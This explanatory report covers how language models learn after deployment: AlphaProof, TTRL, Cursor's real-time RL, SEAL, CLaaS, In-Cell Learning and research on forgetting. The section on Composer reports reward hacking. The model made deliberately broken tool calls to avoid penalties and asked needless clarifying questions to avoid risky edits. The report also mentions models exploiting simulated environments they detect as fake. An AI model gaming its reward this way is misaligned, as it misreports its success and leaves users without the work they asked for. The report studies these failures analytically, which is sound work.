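TTT-Discover works only when partial progress raises the score. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, so if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, gets around this by training on variants of the problem.

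Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, in which a network with 3 billion weights proposes the next step of a proof while a search program explores sequences of steps. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks every step. When the target problem is hard, Google's Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including special cases, generalisations and possible stepping stones. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one and trains on its successes. It succeeds on easier variants first, and the skills it learns from them can carry over to the target. Because Lean checks the proofs, nobody needs to know the answers in advance, and even a false variant is useful if AlphaProof can disprove it.

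At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after experts translated them into Lean by hand. Each solution took two to three days of this training. The table shows its success rates on past Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. A TPU is a Google AI chip.

| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
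|---|---|---|---|
| Search, frozen weights | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, frozen weights | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The rows differ in computing as well as method, since 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much as 12 TPU-hours. Between the first two rows, 360 times more search added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems and 11.5 on the Putnam. If search kept gaining the same number of points for each tenfold increase in computing, 500 TPU-days of search would reach roughly 56% and 53%, not far below the trained system. Search may well level off before then. Hubert and colleagues argue that training on variants often solves problems that more search can't, but their search results stop at 12 TPU-hours, so the table can't confirm this.

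### Training without a checker

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, tried to train a model without a checker. For each question, the model writes 64 answers and the software treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The method trains on a whole set of unlabelled test questions at once, not on a single problem. Zuo and colleagues used eight Nvidia A100 chips and do not report a cost per problem.

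A maths model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. The trained model's individual answers were also more accurate than the frozen model's majority vote on every benchmark in that comparison, so training did more than teach the model to repeat its own majority answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

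It is odd that this works at all, because at the start the vote picked the right answer on only 37% of the AIME questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, but the rewards on a question can be mostly correct even when the update makes the model more likely to get it wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts give 12 three times, 7 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 12, so the six other wrong answers correctly earn nothing, but the only answer that earns a reward is 12.

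Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish an answer within the token limit, which raises scores even if the model's reasoning hasn't changed. On the easiest questions in another benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion weights cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, when the limit was 3,072. But finishing more often can't be the whole explanation, since reasoning models with a much longer limit also gained about 10 points.

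Later work has mostly tried to make majority voting more reliable. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the reward reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic mistake, which more votes won't fix. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores an outside check by using tools to verify answers. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so *Learning on the Job* (2025) could not apply it to coding tasks.

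### What the checker has to do

The checker has to be fast, because TTT-Discover uses it 25,600 times in a run. An AtCoder program gets two seconds per test. The programs for the maths problems could run for up to 10 minutes each, or up to 178 days in total on one machine. If each check were a laboratory experiment or a day-long training run, the method in its current form would be impractical for almost anyone.

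The checker also has to be hard to fool, because otherwise training encourages reward hacking, which is also a problem in deployed models. Lean is about as strict as a checker gets, but a proof is only as useful as the translation of the problem into Lean.

Most checkers are looser. The kernel competition's organisers noted that TTT-Discover's winning kernel stores numbers at low precision. This was within the rules but could make calculations unstable in real workloads. The biologist Eric Sun, who reviewed the gene-activity result, warned that better benchmark scores may not produce new biological insight. In business planning, a solver can return an excellent result for a mathematical model that misdescribes the problem, so *StarOR* (2026) combines several imperfect signals, including whether different attempts agree.

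It helps to test programs on cases not used in training. Jiang and colleagues tested their programs for the lasso, a statistical method, on 15 such cases, some real and some stress tests. Their programs passed all 15, while a rival system's program passed 13.

### What remains after the run

The useful product of a TTT-Discover run is the kernel, algorithm or mathematical construction it finds, not the adapted weights. The method includes nothing meant to keep the adapted model good at other work. AlphaProof similarly starts its specialist from the general model and stops work on a problem once it has a proof.

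The solutions can still help with later training runs, because all AI training runs on GPU kernels or their equivalents. The effect depends on the operation's share of training time. If an operation takes 10% of that time, a kernel that needs 15% less time, which is TTT-Discover's margin over the best human TriMul kernel on the H100, shortens the run by 1.5%. A faster TriMul kernel speeds up protein models, not chatbots. TTT-Discover tried only one kernel used for language models, an attention routine from DeepSeek, and didn't beat the best human entry. A better training algorithm could matter more, but checking one means training models with it, which again takes a lot of compute.

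Training a model with TTRL on one maths benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so a developer would have a reason to keep the trained weights after the run.

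## How do deployed systems turn experience into lasting weight changes?

Cursor, an AI code editor, is the best-documented commercial product that trains its model on user interactions. Its coding model, Composer, reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Unlike most test-time training, this makes lasting changes to the model's weights.

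Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments. This works well because a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but simulating the user is harder. Cursor could have another model play the user, but Composer would learn from that model's errors. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described another problem in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A model in training can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then exploit it to earn a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

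### From users to a new model in five hours

A cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions between users and the current checkpoint. Software in the editor records how people react, and Cursor's servers turn the reactions into rewards. Cassano said the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular piece of work, but he wouldn't discuss the reward in detail. The training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor checks the updated model for serious regressions with its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the scores are good, users get the new version, and their sessions supply the data for the next cycle.

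Moving the weights this quickly takes some engineering. A full copy of Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplies much of Cursor's training infrastructure, explained in the same interview that a single training step leaves many weights unchanged. His system therefore sends only the differences, which can be 20 times smaller than the full model. The transfer usually takes under a minute, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to swap in the new weights. He was describing training in simulation, but Cursor uses the same technology for real-time RL.

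### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

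*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, its chance of success, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows only those suggestions. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, once used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing.

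The training program estimates how to change the weights from this average:

*average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)]*

The formula is correct only if the actions in the average come from the model being updated. Suppose Tab makes one kind of suggestion too often and users reject most of them. A single update might cut these suggestions back to about the right number. If the next update uses the same rejections, it cuts them again, and Tab stops making some suggestions that users would have accepted. New data would contain fewer rejections, so the next update would cut the suggestions less. Cursor therefore gives each new checkpoint to users and collects fresh data before the next update. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

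The program also needs a lot of data for each step because users' reactions are noisy. Suppose users accept 26% of suggestions in some situation, slightly above the 25% threshold. The average reward is only 0.01, but each individual reward is either 0.75 or −0.25, so it would take about 7,700 suggestions for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Tab can collect that much data because it handles over 400 million requests a day.

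Composer's tasks are longer, so each gives less information about which steps went right or wrong. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the program can compare the attempts, but a user's request gets only one. Cassano called the method "pretty inefficient" for this stage of its development, partly because many GPUs sit idle while the system waits for new sessions.

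### What the updates achieved

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if the two figures cover comparable use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before. That helps people who find bad suggestions distracting. However, Tab mostly got better at choosing when to make a suggestion, and these figures are little evidence of whether it writes better code.

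For Composer 1.5, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and compare the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest and come from Cursor's own tests. Cursor did not publish the number of users, the margins of error or the number of five-hour updates behind the gains, so it's unclear how fast the model was improving. The two measures of user satisfaction are also probably close to the rewards Cursor trained on. A measure not used in training, such as the number of bugs found a month later, would be stronger evidence. Cursor doesn't explain the drop in latency, which could simply mean that the model wrote less.

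### Two ways that Composer cheated

Models have more ways to hack their reward in real-time RL than in ordinary training, because any part of the system that collects and scores data can have a flaw. Jackson and colleagues report two cases.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads files and runs programs. Cursor originally threw out any session with an invalid tool call as bad data. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The discarded sessions taught the model nothing directly, but training made ordinary failed attempts less likely. This made all other behavior more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those sessions and counting the broken calls as failures.

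The second was subtler. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and without a fix the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

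Tab's reward had a similar incentive to do less, since showing nothing always earned zero. This was the right design for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. In Composer the same incentive can be a loophole, because someone who asks for a change and gets a question has lost time.

Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because a simulation gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and their complaints expose each hack. This is partly right, but it holds only if the reward matches what users want, and it didn't in either of the two hacks. Cursor caught the second one by monitoring editing rates. Users are also unlikely to complain about problems they haven't noticed. Code with a hidden security flaw can stay in a codebase for years, and Cursor's measure would count it as a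 success.

### What real-time RL depends on

A model has to be good before this kind of training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and it would get no feedback. Cassano said Cursor therefore can't use real-time RL to create a model from scratch, and Dzhulgakov called real-time RL the "cherry on top". Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then trained it on a very large amount of code, and after that with reinforcement learning in simulations, where a failed attempt wastes some GPU time but not a user's time.

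The five-hour cycle may also change. Users currently react to Composer's suggested edits within about an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours between user messages. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. When Cassano gave the interview, his team was trying to shorten the cycle to make training more stable, but he expected to have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations or types of work. Real-time RL suits these because it trains on real sessions from the people who would use them.

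Cursor's later models still relied on long training runs. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 also builds on Kimi K2.5. One of its new training methods inserts a written hint at the step where the model went wrong, which gives more precise feedback than a single reward at the end. Cursor said in its May 2026 announcement that it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing.

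### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Cursor's engineers decide how to turn experience into training data. SEAL, a research system from MIT, lets the model make more of these decisions. Given something new to learn, the model writes a "self-edit", which can contain text to train on, settings such as the learning rate, or both. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

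SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, typically a list of statements that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit with a LoRA adapter. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward for the self-edit. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to high scores. Zweiger and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning algorithms were unstable here, so they used a simpler one that samples several self-edits, keeps those that worked best and fine-tunes the model to write more like them.

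SEAL needs fresh data for much the same reason Cursor does. The value of a self-edit depends on the model that trains on it, so a list of facts that helps one version might be useless to a later version that already knows them.

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

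| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so a company that trained a model directly on its documents might gain very little, even if they contained exactly what the model needed. Most of the gain came from restating the material in a form that was easier to learn from. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, with 50 passages each, a small model wrote these restatements, called self-edits, as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. Part of the improvement came from more detailed self-edits. Asking the model for longer ones also helped, but reinforcement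 learning improved the results further.

The second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The self-edit chose how to generate extra examples, such as by rotating or reflecting the grids, and set the learning rate and number of training passes. A model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles without this training. With self-edits it chose itself, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 72.5% afterwards, while settings designed by people reached 100%. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

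SEAL is also slow to train. Scoring one self-edit means fine-tuning a model and testing it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes needs only a simple text comparison. Two rounds of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take about four to six hours if scored one at a time, even with a fairly small model and short texts. SEAL also needs test questions for every passage, which most new information lacks. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but they didn't try it. The method has no protection against forgetting, and scores on earlier passages fell gradually as the edits accumulated.

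A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), replaces SEAL's fixed template with a freer choice of update strategy. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model, but both studies limit it to training data and settings, and a fixed procedure applies the update.

### CLaaS: learning from a few dozen attempts

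Few organisations have Cursor's traffic, and a company that deploys an agent for its own staff might see only a few hundred sessions a week. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service", for deployments this small. It sits behind an ordinary chat interface, so a developer can connect an existing agent with one line of code.

CLaaS saves each session and its score in a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. A training program runs alongside the live model and repeatedly draws random batches from the buffer to update a LoRA adapter. The system loads each new adapter into the running model without a restart.

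The buffer deliberately breaks the rule about fresh data. Each session stays available for up to a set number of gradient steps, so the system can learn more from it, but by the end the model that produced it is several versions old. To compensate, the program multiplies each example's influence by a ratio:

*ratio = probability of the response now / probability when the model wrote it*

If the current model is half as likely to give a response as the older one was, that response counts half as much. The program also caps this weight so that no single old response can cause a large change. The correction can still fail when responses are too old. With one training algorithm, results improved as the age limit rose to 25 steps and collapsed at 50.

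Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, with one GPU for training and another for answering. Qwen3-8B, the defender, had to follow several complex rules while another model, the attacker, tried to get it to break them during a conversation. The attacker adapted as the defender improved, so a single round of training before release would not have been enough. Before any adaptation, the attacker had cut the defender's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

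After 100 scenarios, the best version of CLaaS succeeded 75.2% of the time. A frozen model with earlier examples in its prompt succeeded 24.1% of the time, no better than the frozen model alone. The 75.2% was measured on scenarios that CLaaS had already trained on. On scenarios it had not yet seen, it averaged 61.2% during training, against 28.3% for the frozen model with examples. The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. The best version used self-distillation, which can learn from written feedback as well as scores, while two other algorithms reached final scores of 49.0% and 43.9%.

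Fallah and colleagues call CLaaS a prototype, and they tested it on one task with one model. In that task, an automatic verifier checked whether the model had broken a rule. Most work given to AI agents has no such verifier, and the researchers hope eventually to take the reward from signals in the environment instead. They also tuned the settings by hand for each method, which a company could not easily do while its agent was serving customers.

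### In-Cell Learning: updates that leave the released file intact

Cursor controls its own servers and can replace a model whenever it wants. Many organisations run models that someone else released, and the test reports and safety reviews for those models apply to one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, which the old reports don't cover. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that this loss of certification, more than GPU time, is the main drawback of continual learning in deployment.

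In-Cell Learning uses a side effect of compression. To save memory, developers often store each weight in 4 bits, as one of 16 values multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose the file stores a weight as 0.30 and the nearest other available values are 0.22 and 0.40. Any number between 0.26 and 0.35 would round to 0.30, so the weight could take any value in that range, called its cell, and still produce the same file. In-Cell Learning stores new knowledge by changing weights within their cells.

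The training program moves each weight according to

*weight in use = stored weight + room × tanh(adjustment)*

where the room is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell, 0.04 in this example. The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, so training can't push a weight out of its cell, however large the adjustment becomes. The program learns the adjustments through two small matrices, much as in LoRA, and saves them in a separate file. For a model with 27 billion weights, this file takes up 0.1 to 0.4 GB, next to 12.2 GB for the released model. Deleting it restores the original exactly.

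The method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into the weights of released Qwen3 and Gemma models. The updated models could combine facts from separate sentences to answer questions that the training text never answered directly. They also correctly answered 78% to 88% of a set of questions about obscure subjects that the original models had got wrong.

Results on software were more mixed. Liu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries, one at a time. Scores rose by 10.7 points wherever the original model's accuracy was below 28%, but only by 2.7 on a library where it already scored 31.1%. The training loss fell normally there too, so an operator who watched only the loss would think the update had worked. The updated models were better at picking the correct parameter name from a list, but the researchers haven't shown that the models write working programs with the libraries.

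The room shrinks as updates accumulate. If an update moves the example weight from 0.30 to 0.33, the nearer edge is only 0.02 away, and the next update has half as much room. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, each new task had about 78% to 85% as much room as the one before. Liu and colleagues estimate that the file could take in about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much as the first task wrote before it was effectively full. The operator can then round all the weights again, which restores the room but produces a new file that Liu and colleagues treat as a major version, to be announced and tested. Average scores on general tests fell by 0.8 points with each of five such versions.

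Rounding again doesn't fully solve the problem. In two runs, the researchers wrote six tasks into a model with 8 billion weights and re-rounded after every second task. The share of a new task that the model learned still fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in the other. This decline in the ability to learn new things is called loss of plasticity.

The unchanged file can also give false comfort. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model behaves differently from the released one, so the original tests don't carry over to it. The limits on each weight don't guarantee a working model either. In one case, an update that had already gone badly wrong stayed wrong when the researchers forced it back inside the cells. The method does give the operator a fixed version to compare against and return to. But it doesn't yet keep the memory savings that made 4-bit files attractive,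 because the experiments expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits to run the model.

### Who decides on each update

The systems differ in who controls what the model learns.

| System | Source of the lessons | Who sets the goal | Who approves an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Users' reactions | Cursor, through the reward | Cursor, mainly on the basis of test suites |
| SEAL | Text that the model writes | The researchers, through the test questions | Nobody checks each one |
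| CLaaS | Scored attempts at live tasks | Whoever supplies the verifier | Nobody; the software loads it automatically |
| In-Cell Learning | Documents or facts that the operator chooses | The operator | The operator, who can withdraw it later |

Users have little say in any of these systems. A programmer who deletes some of Composer's code is helping to train the model, but is probably just trying to fix a program. The programmer can't see what Composer learned from the deletion, and the correction is only one of many users' reactions that shape the model.

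SEAL comes closest to letting the model decide, but the model chooses only what to train on and some of the training settings. Every new passage triggers an update, whether or not the model needs one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn when to update its own weights, perhaps partway through a line of reasoning.

### What the leading laboratories do with their main models

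In late 2026 the leading laboratories still improved their main models mostly by releasing new ones. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. According to its developer documentation, every model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, and the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Updated versions get a new ID. Some older IDs were aliases for the latest snapshot of a version, but since the 4.6 generation, even IDs without a date have been fixed.

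Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, followed this rule. Anthropic's *Release notes* present it as a separate model from Fable 5.1, with its own prices and a guide for developers switching to it. Fable 5.2 also enforces a check that Fable 5.1 applies by default only to newer accounts, so some software that worked with Fable 5.1 would need changes. Businesses that build on a model have good reason to want a fixed version, since an unannounced update could break their products.

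OpenAI also delivers improvements as new named models, sometimes only a week apart. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) listed the launch of GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and of GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The work on the two probably overlapped, but for customers, a new model every week isn't so different from one model that changes every week, except that they can see when the change happens and may be able to keep using the old model.

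Musk's AI company has come closest to describing its main model as learning while deployed. After its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company, then called xAI, said that reports from millions of users let it quickly update the model where its training could be improved, according to CBS News. It released Grok 4.20 as a public test version in February 2026. Musk said in March that the model would get weekly upgrades, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and runs A/B tests before the next release.

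That sounds like Cursor's method on a slower schedule, but there is much less evidence for it. These reports give no figures for week-to-week changes, and they don't separate changes to the weights from changes to the model's instructions.

The two efforts now belong to the same company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and trained its new model, Grok 4.5, alongside it. By December the editor was called Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). The company therefore has one of the leading general-purpose models, the team that built the five-hour cycle, and the coding sessions that feed it.

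## How much do models forget as updates accumulate?

A model updated every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported, goes through about 1,750 updates in a year. Each update trains it on recent sessions, which use only some of its abilities, and the training can damage the others. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, notes that neural networks forget quickly and severely when they learn something new, though early researchers expected them to forget only a little. Large language models still have this problem.

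### How learning one task damages another

A network doesn't keep each skill in its own set of weights. Many weights serve several skills at once, and a gradient step on new data takes no account of the old ones. A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It computes

*answer = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input*

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 3. The model has already learned task A, with both weights at 1. The developer now trains it on task B alone, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25. The first gradient for *w₁* is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so *w₁* rises by 1. The gradient for *w₂* is zero because its input is 0.

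| Steps on task B | *w₁* | *w₂* | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Many | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Every step that improves the answer to B worsens the answer to A by the same amount. The model could do both tasks perfectly with *w₁* at 3 and *w₂* at −1, but training on B alone never reaches those values because it never changes *w₂*. Training on a mixture of A and B reaches them.

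Something similar seems to happen in real models. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, estimated which weights in a 3-billion-weight model mattered most for writing summaries and for completing code. The two sets of weights were mostly different when they trained a separate copy on each task, but overlapped much more when they trained one copy on summaries and then on code. Training on code was therefore likely to change weights that the model needed for summaries, although the overlap doesn't prove that this caused the forgetting.

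### Is there always a trade-off?

Stronger updates teach a model more but also disturb more of what it already knows. Researchers call this tradeoff the stability–plasticity dilemma, where stability means keeping old abilities and plasticity means being able to learn new ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by training a model with 1.3 billion weights under many different settings. With most methods, settings that taught the model more also made it forget more, until the training became so strong that the model learned less too.

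*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) disputes that the trade-off is inevitable. It argues that a large model with spare capacity should be able to learn new material without changing its answers to old questions. The two-weight model fits this argument because one setting of its weights solves both tasks. A model with only one weight that had to answer both 2 and 3 to the same input would have to give up one of the tasks. But spare capacity only guarantees that a good set of weights exists, and training on data from the new task alone may not find it. The paper's clearest demonstration also used a tiny model, with 2 million weights, that learned to add, reverse and sort numbers.

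### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose plasticity, which means it learns each new task worse than it would have learned the same task earlier. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, separated the two effects by testing networks only on the task they had just learned. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and the next task used a new pair. The pairs stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

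The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. Keeping the weights small also helped in many cases. Dohare and colleagues could not run the same study on large language models because a single training run cost millions of dollars.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since done this with smaller models, which had 5 million to 314 million weights outside the embedding table. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the main model never saw, and measured how fast the copy's loss fell.

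Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, and smaller models did so sooner. The two smallest got worse straight after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the turning points:

*number of 5-billion-token blocks before decline = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of weights)^0.83*

Doubling a model's size makes the decline start about 1.8 times later. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Three of the models also declined when the eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task. The researchers measured growing weights, inactive units and attention layers that were no longer useful, but none of these reliably tracked the decline. Training with weight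 decay, a standard way to keep weights small, didn't prevent it.

By this formula, a deployed model the size of Composer 2, with about a trillion weights, would start to lose plasticity after roughly 540 trillion tokens, or about 60 years if each five-hour update used 5 billion tokens. But this estimate extrapolates to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment, and from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where plasticity may not last as long. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with a standard reinforcement learning method, its performance collapsed after about 3 million time steps even though the task never changed. In-Cell Learning also lost much of its ability to absorb new tasks within six updates.

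Forgetting is the more immediate problem, because it can show up after a handful of updates.

### Twenty facts, one after another

In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues published the most careful test of this on language models, *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They invented facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, and trained a model on 20 of them in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is colder than −10 °C. The main model was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next, so each new fact was added to a model that the earlier ones had already changed.

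The questions tested more than recall. One asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient marking also accepted answers that stated the relevant fact without using it. Before training, the model got 4% of the answers right under lenient marking, and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt.

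O'Neill and colleagues compared repeated-statement training, which used the same sentence in two fixed formats, with varied-example training, which used 24 different texts per fact. The varied texts included rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence of the fact in some situation, and a contrast with the common belief. Right after training on a single fact, models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. The repeated-statement models could recite the fact but often couldn't use it, and training them for eight times as many steps didn't consistently help.

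The researchers also tried distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The teacher was a copy of the same model with the fact in its prompt, while the student's prompt left the fact out. In off-policy distillation, the student trained on answers the teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. After the 20th fact, the researchers tested the model on the first 19, with strict grading.

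| Training method | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

A second set of invented facts gave a similar result, 2.9% for repeated statements and 36.8% for varied examples. SEAL had already shown that restating a passage in different ways helps a model learn it. This study found that varied restatements also help the model keep what it learned before.

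The reason lay in the later updates. O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model, then ten more, and varied the training data for the first fact separately from the data for the later ones. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
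| First fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the researchers taught the later facts changed the result by almost 38 points, but how they taught the first fact made no clear difference. So a developer can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because whether the model remembers it depends on every later update.

Repetition probably does so much harm because drilling one sentence teaches the model to produce that sentence in reply to almost anything. The wrong answers suggest this: when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The size of the updates may also matter, since repeated statements moved the weights further than varied examples did, and the researchers didn't control for this.

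### What remains of a forgotten fact

O'Neill and colleagues also found that the model kept traces of facts it seemed to have forgotten. They measured the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact before training, right after training and at the end of the sequence. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from repeated statements but failed every question about it by the end. In the median of these cases, 69% of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained.

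Forgetting may therefore be partly a failure to retrieve knowledge that is still in the weights. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers. Some of the remaining probability could also reflect familiarity with the sentence format, which the later updates kept reinforcing.

The model's other abilities also got worse, even with varied examples. On 100 general questions about school maths, academic knowledge and following a format, its average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the 20 updates. That is a very large loss for learning 20 facts, at least with the settings used here. Its score for using a new fact supplied in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%.

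### Rehearsing old material

The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes earlier training data into each update. In the two-weight example, it supplies the gradient for *w₂* that task B lacks. A small amount can be enough. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a model that had learned to reason from repeated copies of the same solutions, which made the skill fragile. This model lost an extra 13.1 points in further training. When 6.25% of each later batch consisted of the model's own earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers tested replay only with a gentle form of further training.

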